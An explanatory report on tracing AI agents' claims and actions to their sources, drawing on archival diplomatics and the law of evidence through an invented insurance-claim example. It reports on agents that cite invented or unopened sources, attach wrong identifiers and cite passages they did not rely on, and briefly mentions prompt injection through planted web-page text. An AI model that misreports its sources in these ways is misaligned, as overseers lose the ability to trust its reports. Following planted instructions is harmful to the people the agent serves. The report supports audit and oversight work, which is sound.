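# Tracing AI agents' claims and actions to their sources: lessons from archives and the law of evidence

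## What it means to trace an agent's claim or action

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that looks up information and carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction from a person. Tracing a claim or action means finding out which of the materials the agent received led to it, and whether those materials justify it. The person who needs to know, whom this report calls the overseer, may be a manager defending a decision, an auditor, a regulator or a customer with a complaint.

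An overseer can trace an agent's claim or action through the citations the agent attached to its text and the log the software kept while the agent ran. Engineers who design these citations and logs can learn from two disciplines that have long dealt with comparable material, archival diplomatics and the law of evidence. Archival diplomatics is the study of how documents come to deserve trust. In the law of evidence, courts ask for a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it, from collection to presentation.

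### Language models, agents and logs

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training it on an enormous body of writing adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, which retain much of the information in that writing. The model can therefore give the date of a well-known event without a document in its input, an ability researchers call parametric memory. This makes tracing harder because a date from training looks the same in the output as a date from an input document.

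A language model by itself only writes text. It becomes an agent when the software around it gives it tools, such as a web search, a database lookup or a bank transfer. Willison (2025) reports a definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, "models using tools in a loop". In this loop, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software outside the model detects the call, runs the tool and adds the reply to the model's input. The model then writes either another tool call or a final answer.

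For example, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, describes an agent with three tools for searching the web, opening web pages and searching scientific papers. Every search returns short excerpts, each with its own identifier. The agent's instructions allow it to open only addresses that an earlier search returned. In its report, it must mark each substantial claim with the identifiers of the excerpts that support it, and it must never invent an identifier.

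Fetching documents, or pieces of them, into the model's input is called retrieval. In simpler systems a programmer fixes the steps in advance. The software might fetch five passages, for example, and the model answers from them. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, whose account Willison recommends in *Building effective agents*, call these systems workflows and keep the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. An overseer can tell from a workflow's code which kind of document went into which step, but needs a record of the particular run to tell this for an agent, because an agent may take a different route each time.

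That record is the agent log, the stored sequence of entries describing what an agent received, produced and did during a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists what a log may contain, including instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, messages between agents, actions and final responses. An overseer tries to work out provenance, the recorded origin and history of a thing, from these entries. The most important materials are the agent's sources, meaning anything the agent received from outside itself and could have relied on, such as a document, a web page or a tool's reply.

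With earlier systems, a bad answer did harm only if someone believed it, but agents can also act directly on the systems they connect to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, stresses this difference. It counts unrecorded actions among the hazards of agents because it is hard to investigate them, check them against the rules or hold anyone accountable for them. It recommends logging each tool call with its parameters and output, among other practices.

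### An insurer's agent

The example used throughout is invented. An insurer uses an agent to handle a claim for storm damage to a roof, and the log of the run has eight events.

| Event | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request to handle the claim arrives | Input |
| 2 | The agent issues a search query | Tool call |
| 3 | An engineer's report comes back | Tool reply |
| 4 | The policy terms come back | Tool reply |
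| 5 | A web page comes back | Tool reply |
| 6 | The agent drafts the sentence "the roof was last inspected in March 2024", citing the engineer's report | Model's text |
| 7 | A manager approves | Human decision |
| 8 | The agent pays $8,400 | Action |

Suppose the policyholder, or the insurer's own auditor, later disputes the inspection date or the payment. "Where did this come from?" sounds like one question, but it contains four:

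1. Existence: is the cited document or page real?
2. Receipt: did the agent receive it, and how much of it?
3. Support: does its content back the claim, or justify the action?
4. Influence: would the agent have written or done something different without it?

### How the four answers come apart

Checking whether a cited source exists takes more than clicking its link, because a dead link may once have led to a real page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) automatically checked 53,090 web addresses in the output of ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025. When an address failed to open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy from any date, and as real but since gone offline if it had one.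 Between 3% and 13% of addresses, depending on the system, were invented by this measure. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so about two thirds of its dead links had once worked. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. An overseer can therefore learn little from a dead link alone. The archive check can also be wrong, because it counts a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and was never archived. A snapshot, meaning a stored copy of the source exactly as the agent received it, would make the archive check unnecessary.

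An agent may cite a real page that it never opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the logs of several current systems. OpenAI's Luna 5.6, equipped with web search, cited 496 pages across 65 reports and opened 95 of them, or 19%. For the rest, it relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited, but Anthropic's search tool also returns page content in encrypted form, so an outsider cannot tell how much text reached the model that way. QUEST, an open research agent, visited 74% of its cited links, but a second model read each page and passed on only an extract. The same check is impossible for Google's Gemini Deep Research, because the product delivers a finished report and a set of links with no record of browsing.

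An agent often receives only a few lines of a source, and the missing lines may contain the qualifications. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna the full text of the pages it had cited and told it to keep its conclusions in line with the evidence, the share of claims materially stronger than the evidence fell from 29% to 12%. Either measure alone had much less effect.

A citation can lead to a real publication that doesn't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions. In one answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and gave an identifier from PubMed, the standard index of biomedical literature. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its prose, but the identifier belongs to an eye-disease study that never mentions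 a vaccine. Of the 4,863 citations in Jeong's test, only 0.7% failed to resolve, but an AI judge found that 15.9% of those that did resolve pointed to the wrong paper. A judge from a different model family put the rate at 10.6%, so the exact rate is uncertain. At either rate, checking only whether links resolve would have missed most of the bad citations.

Influence is the hardest of the four to establish, because reading alone is not enough. Somebody has to change the input and see whether the output changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took answers containing a fact, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that fact with a false one in every passage and asked again. If the model now gave the false version, it had relied on the passages; if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six small open models,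 between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. In the unaltered run, such a citation may point to a passage that does contain the fact. The citation is then correct but not faithful, because a faithful citation must also name a source that influenced the claim.

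A source can also shape an answer without being cited. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, asked a small model whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, then removed the retrieved documents one at a time and regenerated the answer. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones shifted the output. The number seven deserves little weight because it comes from a single example, a change of wording alone counts as a shift, and the cut-off for "influential" depends on the median score within that example. Even so, the result shows why readers cannot assume that the documents an answer cites are the ones that influenced it.

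The difference between support and influence can be more dangerous for actions. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output may change a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's stored memory may cause an action without supporting it.

### What an overseer would ask about the sentence and the payment

The sentence at event 6 makes a claim about the world and names its source, so all four questions apply directly. Did an engineer write the report? Did event 3 return the whole document or an excerpt, and if an excerpt, did it include the inspection date? Does the report give March 2024 as the date of an inspection, or only as the date on its cover? The word "last" needs separate support, because a report from March 2024 cannot rule out an inspection in June. Did the agent take the date from the report, or from the request at event 1 or the web page at event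 5, which might also have contained it? The log shows that the agent received the report before it wrote the sentence, so the report could have influenced the sentence, but the log doesn't show whether it did. To learn more, the insurer would have to change the date in the report and run the agent again.

The payment at event 8 has no citation, so an overseer has to start from the log. Casper and Mindermann give the basic questions for any action, which are which agent did it, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation. In the insurer's case the authorisation is presumably the manager's approval at event 7, so it matters what the manager saw. Approving the drafted sentence is different from approving a payment of $8,400 to a particular account. The overseer would also want to know where the figure came from and whether the policy terms at event 4 allow it. The overseer should also suspect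 the web page, because outsiders can plant hidden instructions in a page to steer an agent that retrieves it, an attack known as prompt injection. Finally, the overseer would need to check that the money moved. An entry in the agent's log shows that the agent called the payment tool, but the bank's own entry is better evidence that the payment went through because it is an independent record, meaning one from a system the agent does not control.

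### What a hash can and cannot settle

In all these questions, we assume that the report in the insurer's files today is the one that came back at event 3. The usual way to check is with a hash, a short fixed-length string that is computed from data and in practice changes whenever the data change. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. If the software computes and stores the hash of the engineer's report on arrival, an overseer can compute it again a year later and compare the two. If someone has changed "March 2024" to "March 2023" in the file, the hashes will not match.

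There are more possible files than possible hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist. Checking a file by its hash relies on nobody being able to find them. An ordinary computer can now do so in seconds for MD5, an older hash function, but published collision attacks on SHA-256 work only on weakened versions of it. The more practical weakness is that anyone who can alter the report and overwrite its stored hash can make the two match. This is why tamper-evident designs chain hashes together and store some of them with an outside party.

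Even a well-kept hash can check only integrity, which means that a record has not changed since a stated moment. An overseer may also care about completeness, which means that every event within a log's scope has an entry, and truth, which means that what a record states was the case. If the engineer wrote down the wrong date, the report's hash will still match. The log's existing entries will also pass their checks if the agent ran a second search that contradicted the report and the software never logged it.

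Gaps of this kind can arise without bad intent. Singha Roy and colleagues measured page openings by OpenAI's models and found that entries labelled as page openings recorded only about a quarter of them. The rest appeared inside the replies to other calls.

### Who writes the citation and who writes the log

The model produced the citation "engineer's report" at event 6 by the same process as the words "March 2024", so whatever led it to a wrong date could also lead it to a wrong source. An instruction never to invent identifiers, like the one in *DEEPRUBRIC*, does not guarantee that the model will comply. Software can check afterwards that an identifier belongs to an excerpt the agent received. This check establishes existence and receipt, but not whether the excerpt supports the claim or influenced it.

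A log can be written without the model taking part. In the system that Faizan and Alharthi built, a server sits between the model and the documents and records each request and each resource it returns. Wang and colleagues call a link between two items in a run "instrumented" if the software emitted it during the run, "declared" if the agent asserted it, and "inferred" if a person or another model judged it afterwards. They rank declared links, which include citations, as the weakest. Software can record that the report came back at event 3, so that link can be instrumented. Whether the report supports the inspection date is a judgement about content, which software can't simply observe, so that link can only be declared or inferred.

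Many logs, though, also store the model's stated reasoning, which is the model's account rather than the software's. The software's record shows only that the model produced those words at that point in the run, not whether they describe what actually drove the output. If the agent can write to the log file, readers can no longer tell the software's entries from the agent's.

Even an entry with a good author can be altered after it is written. The published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed mention no signing or other protection against later changes. Without such protection, a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. In the storm-damage case, that is the insurer, which would also have to defend the payment.

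## How archivists decide whether a record can be trusted

Medieval monasteries, like the insurer, had a stake in the records they kept. Their charters proved their own rights and privileges, so they stood to gain if readers believed a false one. Scholars developed diplomatics to tell genuine charters from forgeries, and archivists later adapted it to modern records.

### Forged charters and Mabillon's treatise

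In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic if it was kept in the right place, such as a temple, a treasury or a public archive. Luciana Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989) recounts how people abused this rule by depositing forgeries in record offices. An organisation that trusts a log entry merely because it is on the log server follows the same rule. The emperor Justinian's legal code introduced practical tests of authenticity, but these covered only the outward form of recent documents, and the authorities often based political and religious claims on much older ones. In the fifteenth century, the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla used historical criticism to show that one of these older documents, which purported to record a fourth-century donation from the emperor Constantine to the pope, was a forgery.

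In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published general rules for judging old parchments. He applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I and declared it a forgery. His verdict discredited all the charters of that dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Duranti calls the verdict an error, but History of Information's *Mabillon Founds the Formal Study of Palaeography and Diplomatics* credits him with proving the forgery. Even if he was right, one forged charter was a poor reason to doubt a whole archive. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, the treatise that founded the discipline of diplomatics. He sorted about 200 documents into broad categories and examined their material, ink, language, script, punctuation, abbreviations, set phrases, signatures, seals and office notes. An examiner could then compare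 a doubtful charter with others of its kind.

### How an examiner reads a document

According to a later part of *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1991), examiners begin with features they can see without reading the document, such as the writing material, script, seals and annotations. Then they examine its internal parts. A formal opening gives the persons, date, place and subject, the main text contains the action, and a formal closing holds the signatures and other means of validation. The examiners check whether all these features fit the document's stated time, place and office. In medieval papal records, for example, a privilege was usually on pale, almost transparent parchment and an executive order on yellowish parchment, so an examiner would need to explain why a privilege was on yellowish parchment.

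Duranti notes that a document's opening and closing give an examiner at least as much to work with as the main text. A forger can write any text that suits the purpose, but has to guess an office's habits correctly. Annotations, such as a registry number, a date of receipt or a note of transmission, are especially useful because other people add them as the document moves through a procedure. Each one connects the document to somebody else's work.

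An examiner of the engineer's report in the storm-damage case would therefore check three things before considering the inspection date: whether the letterhead matches the firm's other reports from that year, whether the firm employs the engineer who signed, and whether the insurer numbered the report in its mail register on the day it supposedly arrived.

### Reliable, accurate, authentic

A document can pass all these tests and still be wrong. *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti's 1994 conference paper, explains why by separating two kinds of trust. Reliability is a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact. It depends only on whether the record's form is complete and how much control there was over the procedure that produced it. A complete form usually has at least a date and a signature, which ties a person to the content. Control comes from rules about who may sign, who else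 must record the same fact, and how the record moves and where it goes afterwards.

Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one and sends it through the records office, but emails the other directly to the employee without copying the records office or requesting a receipt. Both memos are originals, but the employee can safely act on the first and should check the second. A copy can even be more reliable than its original. For example, Roman municipal officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and this public procedure gave the transcripts a standing that the originals lacked.

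Authenticity, a different quality, means that a record is what it is presented as and that nobody has tampered with it or corrupted it. Its two parts are identity (the facts that distinguish the record from every other) and integrity. Duranti's *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* (2009) adds accuracy, which is the truthfulness, exactness, precision or completeness of the individual data in a record. Older diplomatics had no separate concept of accuracy, but digital records need one because data can easily change when it moves between systems.

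A seal protects only a document's authenticity. Like a hash, it can show only that the document hasn't changed since someone attached the seal. Duranti gives the example of an electronic message written outside any controlled procedure. An electronic seal or time stamp makes the message an authentic record but doesn't make its content any more dependable.

If the insurer's software sealed the sentence about the roof and the date in it was wrong, the log would hold an authentic record of a false statement. Duranti concludes that authentic but unreliable records are of no use. That is too strong for an agent log, because a policyholder who disputes the claim needs proof that the agent wrote the sentence, whether or not it was true.

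According to Duranti, people who rely on a record need to know that it was made under controlled conditions, soon after the events, by a competent person who had a duty to get it right or an interest in doing so. When software stores a tool's reply, the entry largely meets the conditions for control and timing. When a model composed the text, it is much harder to say who was competent and who had the duty.

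### The archival bond and the custodian

Archivists also base their trust in a record on its link to the other records from the same activity, which they call the archival bond. Duranti directed InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) gives the fullest definition of the bond. Every record has one, which arises when someone makes or receives the record and sets it aside, and the record's purpose determines it. A paper record's place in a folder often showed the bond. A digital system needs an explicit sign of it, such as a file number, but InterPARES found that many systems had none.

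Every entry in an agent log would carry a run identifier and the insurance claim number. The policy terms, the manager's approval and the bank's payment record would carry the claim number too. Time order alone isn't enough to link related records, because a busy server mixes entries from many runs. Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, makes a similar objection to blockchains, shared ledgers that store hashes in the order people upload them. Neighbouring hashes may come from unrelated organisations, and nothing on the ledger connects records of the same business.

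Two records can share the bond without one having influenced the other. The web page at event 5 and the payment at event 8 belong to the same activity, so an archivist would keep them together even if the page had no effect on the payment.

Archivists also consider who keeps the records. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* requires a trusted custodian to show that it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them, and that it can look after them. The insurer fails the first condition whenever a policyholder disputes a payment. The company that supplied the agent may fail it too, if the log could reveal a fault in its product. An outside archive would qualify more easily, but it would hold the policyholder's private documents. Duranti's 2009 article reports a simpler arrangement from the forensic literature, in which a third party holds only the hash. The insurer could still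 lose or destroy the documents, but it could no longer change them unnoticed.

### What the InterPARES requirements would mean for an agent log

InterPARES divides its 2002 requirements according to who holds the records. The benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, apply while the records are still with their creator, the organisation that made or received them in its work. The more of these requirements the creator meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the grounds for presuming that its records are authentic.

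Requirement A.1 covers the facts that must stay attached to every record. The facts about identity are the names of the people involved, the matter, the dates, the archival bond and any attachments. The facts about integrity are the office handling the matter, the office that keeps the official record, and any annotations or technical changes.

The names are hard to assign when a model composes the record. InterPARES distinguishes the author, who has the authority to issue the record or in whose name it is issued, from the writer, who composes the content, and the originator, from whose electronic address it is sent. For the sentence at event 6, the author would be the insurer, the originator would be whoever holds the account the agent runs under, and the addressee would be the manager. But InterPARES defines the writer as a person or organisation with the authority and capacity to compose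 the content, and a model is neither a person nor an organisation. For the writer, the log could give the model's exact version and the office responsible for its use.

For the engineer's report, the log should also keep the date on the document, the time the agent received it at event 3, and the time the software filed it. With a single time stamp, an overseer could not tell whether the report was already a year old when the agent received it.

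| Benchmark requirement | What the creator must do | What this would mean for an agent log |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Access privileges | Decide who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and enforce it | The agent's account cannot edit or delete entries, and a separate trail lists every administrator who touches them |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | Prevent, detect and repair losses, with back-ups and a trail of changes since the last one | Back-ups cover entries and snapshots together, and a crash between the approval and the payment leaves a visible gap |
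| A.4 Media and technology | Protect records when storage decays or software changes | Old runs stay readable after the supplier changes the log format |
| A.5 Documentary forms | Set the form of record that each procedure requires | Every tool call has the same fields, including the tool's name, its inputs, its reply and the time |
| A.6 Authentication | Where the law or the organisation requires it, decide who certifies which records, and how | A named officer can certify the log of a disputed payment |
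| A.7 Authoritative record | Say which of several copies is the official one | The insurer chooses between its own log, the supplier's copy and the copy in its monitoring software |
| A.8 Removal and transfer | Decide what documentation must leave the live system with the records | The agent's instructions, tool descriptions and model version go with the entries |

The baseline requirements, B.1 to B.3, apply once the records move to a preserver such as an archive. The preserver must meet all three before it can vouch for its copies.

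Under requirement B.1, an archive must control the transfer, storage and copying of records, which includes keeping custody unbroken and proving that copying leaves the content unchanged. An archive that receives the roof claim would check that all eight events had arrived, with the snapshots they refer to. Under requirement B.2, the archive must record when each copy was made, who was responsible, how the copy relates to what the creator handed over, and what effect the copying had. If an export tool cuts long tool replies short, the archive must say so where readers will see it. Otherwise an overseer might conclude that the agent never received a passage that the export tool had removed. Under requirement B.3, the archive must describe the whole body of records, including any changes since the creator made them. For the insurer's logs, those changes would include conversions to new formats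 and the removal of bank details.

These requirements rest on a looser standard of integrity than a hash check. InterPARES treats a record as intact if the message it was meant to convey is unaltered, even when the stored bits are different. A plain-text copy of an email can be authentic if it clearly shows the sender, recipients, date and content, while a copy of a map must keep its colours. By this standard, an archive can convert a log to a new format without compromising its integrity, although every hash will change and any digital signature will no longer verify. Duranti's 2022 lecture describes a North American practice in which the recipient of a signed document verifies the signature, removes it, and notes both facts in the record's metadata (the descriptive data kept with it).

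The stricter test is better for a snapshot of a source, because an investigator who wants to rerun the agent with a different inspection date needs the exact text the model received. A conversion that keeps only the message could drop an instruction hidden in the web page.

### Presuming and verifying

Archivists and courts have traditionally presumed that records are authentic if an organisation relies on them in its ordinary business. InterPARES considers this too weak for electronic records and also requires evidence of how the organisation made and kept them, as set out in the benchmark requirements. The result is still a presumption, because archivists infer that the records are authentic from how the system holding them works.

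When the presumption is weak, someone has to verify the records by examining them and comparing them with information from elsewhere. InterPARES lists comparing them with copies or back-up tapes held elsewhere, checking registers of incoming and outgoing mail, analysing the text, forensically analysing the medium, studying audit trails, and getting testimony from a trusted third party. To verify the engineer's report, the insurer could ask the engineer's firm for its copy and look for the delivery in the mail gateway's records.

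An insurer with thousands of claims can't examine every run this way. It would presume routine logs authentic and verify only the disputed ones. This works only if the means of verification exist before the dispute begins, because nobody can create an independent record of last year's delivery today.

### Digital records forensics and paradata

A record is hardest to verify once it has left the system that produced it. This can happen quickly to an agent log if the supplier updates the software or withdraws the model. *Building Foundations for Digital Records Forensics* (Xie, 2011) describes a project, run from 2008 to 2011, in which specialists in records management, law and police investigation looked for ways to judge the authenticity of such records. Duranti, one of the project's leaders, proposed a new discipline, digital records forensics, that would combine diplomatics with computer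 forensics.

Computer forensics adds two rules for handling records. The first, non-interference, is that an examiner's method must not change the original. The second, identifiable interference, is that any change must be recognisable as the examiner's. Suppose an investigator asks the insurer's agent why it paid $8,400, and the question and answer end up in the log of the disputed run. This breaks the first rule but meets the second if those entries carry the investigator's name and the date.

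Forensic examiners also separate what people write on computers from what programs generate. The manager's approval is a person's statement, so its reliability depends on whether the manager was truthful and accurate, while the reliability of the time stamp beside it depends on whether the program that produced it worked properly. The agent's sentence about the roof is harder to classify, because a program generated it but it reads like a person's statement. The model can work exactly as its developers built it and still give a false date, so an overseer who shows that the software was running normally has shown very little about whether the sentence is true.

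Archivists now face the same difficulty themselves, because they have begun to use AI to classify and describe records. InterPARES's answer is paradata, which is information about the procedures and tools used to create or process a record, and about the people who used them. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) traces the word to survey research in the late 1990s, when Mick Couper saw value in recording respondents' keystrokes and cursor movements alongside their answers. Scholars who digitally reconstruct historical sites later used the word for records of their own choices, including where they guessed because the evidence had run out.

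Some specialists think the word "paradata" is unnecessary. Mark Mudge, who works on digital heritage, calls the line between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference", though he agrees that people should document the process. Cameron and colleagues accept that paradata is a kind of metadata and define it by its purpose, which is to explain how a thing came to be as it is. Such explanations are useful in agent logs. If a second model condenses each web page, as in QUEST, a log that stores the extract as "the page" misleads the reader. A log with paradata would also record the second model's version, its instructions and who set it up.

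Paradata can't fully explain why a model produced a particular output. Cameron and colleagues point out that explanations of complex models usually come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first, or from changing the input and observing how the output changes. A log can store such an explanation, but should label it as a later analysis.

### Unstable forms and missing authors

InterPARES tested its theory on working computer systems. Heather MacNeil, who chaired the group behind the 2002 requirements, reports in *Providing Grounds for Trust II* that surprisingly many of the systems in the early case studies did not appear to contain records. Their contents kept changing and had no fixed form, although in some cases the researchers had too little information to judge. The group had also hoped to list the features that make each type of record authentic, but it could not, because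 those features depended too heavily on the institution and the procedure.

According to Duranti's 2009 article, a changing digital object can count as a record if fixed rules limit the changes and the same query always returns the same result. Agents often fail this test because the same request can lead to a different search and answer. But each entry in an agent's log can pass once software has written it to a store that the agent can't change. For any system whose contents keep changing, Duranti similarly recommends redesigning it to produce fixed records or moving the material into a system that holds only fixed records. If the agent rewrites its stored notes between runs, the log also needs a snapshot of them each time the agent reads them.

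MacNeil's findings also count against using a single log format for every agent. She suggests starting from individual systems and their procedures and generalising later. The insurer would therefore ask what a claims handler has to justify before choosing the log's fields. Several organisations in her study named audit trails as an important safeguard, but the researchers could not establish which actions the trails captured or what they recorded about each one. Many organisations felt safe with passwords and other general controls, and MacNeil thought their confidence was often clearly misplaced.

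Seals, signatures and office formulas helped show that a record was authentic partly because they were hard to forge. Correct form is now weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a convincing letterhead or a properly formatted citation with no extra effort. In Jeong's vaccine example, the PubMed identifier was wrong but correctly formatted. An overseer of an agent therefore has to rely less on how a text looks and more on the procedure around it, above all on entries that software wrote without the model's involvement.

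In diplomatics, a record should also have someone who answers for it. Duranti warns in the 2022 lecture that responsibility is very hard to assign when an AI system makes the decision. The insurer can meet the formal requirement by naming the manager as the responsible person. The policyholder then has someone to hold to account, but the sentence is more reliable only if the manager checked it. A manager who saw the draft without the engineer's report could not have known whether the date was right, so the log should record what was on the screen when the manager approved the draft.

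### Objections to neutrality and unbroken custody

Many archivists reject the idea that archives are neutral stores of evidence. Verne Harris, writing about the government archives of apartheid South Africa, described what survives there as a sliver of a sliver, because officials destroyed some records and archivists then selected from the rest. Tom Nesmith argued that a record's origins extend well beyond the person who wrote it. His example is a fur trader's journal from 1802–03. The trader wrote it on birchbark, a practice of Aboriginal communities, and it was later shaped by the family that kept it and the editors and translators who published it.

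Agent logs involve similar choices. A supplier decides which events to record, a search engine's ranking determines which pages the agent finds, and an engineer decides when old entries are deleted. Naming "the agent" as the log's creator hides these decisions.

MacNeil replies that archivists should document their choices, with defensible reasons for what they keep and an honest account of their compromises. She accepts that nobody can or should preserve every change. A custodian also doesn't need to be neutral to be trusted, since an archive may have a strong view of history and still have no motive to change a date in an engineer's report. Trusted custody addresses tampering better than omission, because a custodian can't protect an entry that the software never wrote.

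The critics' case is even stronger for the model's stated reasoning. Archival theory treats records as impartial because people make them to get something done, without thinking about what later readers will ask. If a developer instructs a model to explain its steps for an auditor, that reason for treating the explanation as impartial no longer applies.

Some InterPARES researchers criticize relying on unbroken custody. MacNeil explains that no one can store an electronic record in the form people read. Software rebuilds the record from stored bits each time, which can introduce errors even if the file never leaves custody. The project therefore extended the chain of custody to a "chain of preservation", which also covers storage, retrieval and display. A log viewer that hides failed tool calls would break this chain, even if the insurer kept the underlying file secure.

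Custody can also preserve a forgery. Duranti notes in the 2022 lecture that diplomatists consider a forged document inauthentic, while archivists consider it an authentic record of the organisation that received it and relied on it in its business. The archivist's view is more useful for an agent log. If an outsider planted false text in the web page at event 5, an investigator needs that text exactly as the agent received it, with a note that the archive vouches for the accuracy of the copy but not for the truth of what the page said.

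## How courts and forensic examiners trace evidence

Archivists keep records for many possible uses, but a court needs evidence to settle a disputed fact between two parties. It therefore first asks only whether an item is what the party offering it claims it is. US lawyers call proving this authentication. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in the federal courts, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine. If the item looks like many others, that evidence is usually a chain of custody.

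### One item from seizure to courtroom

Suppose a police officer finds a bag of white powder in a car. The officer seals the bag, writes the date and case number on the seal, and takes the bag to an evidence room, where a clerk signs for it. A chemist later signs it out, breaks the seal, tests a sample and seals the bag again. At trial, the prosecutor wants to show the jury that the chemist tested the powder from the car. Nobody can tell that by looking at the powder, so the officer and the chemist testify about who had the bag and when. Without that testimony, the result may be irrelevant, because the chemist may have tested some other powder.

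In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), a case about marijuana from a fishing trawler, a federal appeals court held that a missing link in the chain of custody does not keep an item out of court if other proof shows that the item is genuine and not materially altered. The court asked whether the testimony was complete enough to make it improbable that the item had been swapped or tampered with.

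FindLaw's *United States v. Vitrano*, a 2014 federal appeals court opinion, describes a chain of custody for digital evidence. Thomas Vitrano, who was in prison for firearms offences, tried to shorten his sentence with a forged certificate cancelling an old conviction. The certificate differed from genuine ones in printing method, formatting, font size and type of paper, features similar to those Mabillon compared in medieval charters. At Vitrano's perjury trial, the government played recordings of two of his phone calls from prison. The table compares the recordings' route to the courtroom with the route the engineer's report might take in the storm-damage case.

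| Step | Vitrano's phone calls | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The prison phone system records calls under each inmate's code and uses voice recognition to stop inmates borrowing codes | The engineer's firm sends the report to the insurer |
| Search | A technician finds the calls made with Vitrano's code | A search tool returns the report at event 3 |
| Copy | A lieutenant puts 27 calls on two CDs | The agent's software stores a snapshot |
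| Storage | A federal agent keeps the CDs | The log server keeps the snapshot |
| Presentation | The federal agent prepares the trial exhibit | An auditor opens the snapshot in a log viewer |

The lieutenant and the federal agent testified, but the technician did not. Vitrano argued that the technician's absence violated a defendant's constitutional right to cross-examine the people who testify against them. The court disagreed, because preparing an exhibit for trial is not in itself testimony. Vitrano also argued that the government had not established the chain of custody. The court found the evidence of custody more than sufficient, relying on two rules. Under the presumption of regularity, judges assume that the police did not tamper with an item in their custody unless there is evidence that they did. And a gap in the chain normally affects how much the jury relies on the item (its weight),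 rather than whether the jury may consider it (its admissibility).

An insurer can borrow the rule about gaps more easily than the presumption. A log with a missing entry is still worth reading, but an auditor can rely on it less where a substitution could have happened. The presumption is harder to borrow because the court applied it to police custody, while the insurer holds the log of a payment it has to defend. Even for the police, the presumption can be generous. The UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*, a manual for North Carolina's courts, lists a case in which judges found no error in admitting DNA evidence although the defence suggested that the lead detective had motive and opportunity to plant it. The defence could at least question the detective in front of the jury, which is not possible with a search tool.

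### Text is more like a powder than a gun

According to the UNC School of Government's manual, courts require a detailed chain of custody only when an item is not readily identifiable, or when it is open to alteration and there is reason to believe that somebody altered it. A witness can recognise a gun by its serial number or an odd scratch, so North Carolina judges have admitted an AK-47 rifle despite an argument that someone could have altered it. In the manual's cases on drugs and blood samples, courts usually relied on testimony from the people who collected and tested them, or on an intact seal.

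A stored document resembles the powder. If someone changes "March 2024" to "March 2023" in the engineer's report, the new file looks just as genuine as the old one. Courts can still accept digital items without a detailed chain of custody. In *State v. Snead* (2016), the case from which the manual takes its rule, the North Carolina Supreme Court did not require one for a shop's surveillance video because the defendant, who admitted being the person on the video, gave no reason to doubt it. Someone overseeing an agent should be stricter, because an edit to a text file may leave nothing that would make anyone suspicious.

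Hashing the report gives it something like a serial number. A hash is better at revealing alterations, because in practice any edit to a file changes its hash, while a gun keeps its serial number when someone replaces the barrel. But a hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. If the insurer's software hashes the report a week after event 3, the insurer needs an ordinary chain of custody for that week.

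The report may pass through several people or programs before it is hashed. North Carolina allows prosecutors to prove the chain of custody for laboratory evidence with signed statements, in which each person confirms delivering the item to the next person on or about a given date. This works only if the prosecution gives notice and the defendant doesn't object. Each software service could similarly record the hash of what it received, the hash of what it passed on and the name of the next service. If a service's two hashes differ, the auditor knows that service changed the document.

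Some changes to evidence are harmless. North Carolina's judges have accepted that a rock of cocaine crushed to powder is still the same evidence, but they excluded drugs after an officer combined substances found in a defendant's living room. Converting a report from PDF to plain text is more like crushing the rock, if all the words and tables survive. Joining excerpts from three web pages without marking where each one starts is more like combining the substances, because nobody can then tell which page a sentence came from.

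### What a certificate can prove

Courts have long been able to authenticate machine output under Rule 901(b)(9), which allows a party to describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. This used to require a witness in court or an agreement between the parties, which was a burden when nobody seriously doubted the item. Since December 2017, two more rules have let a qualified person certify this in writing, with notice to the other side.

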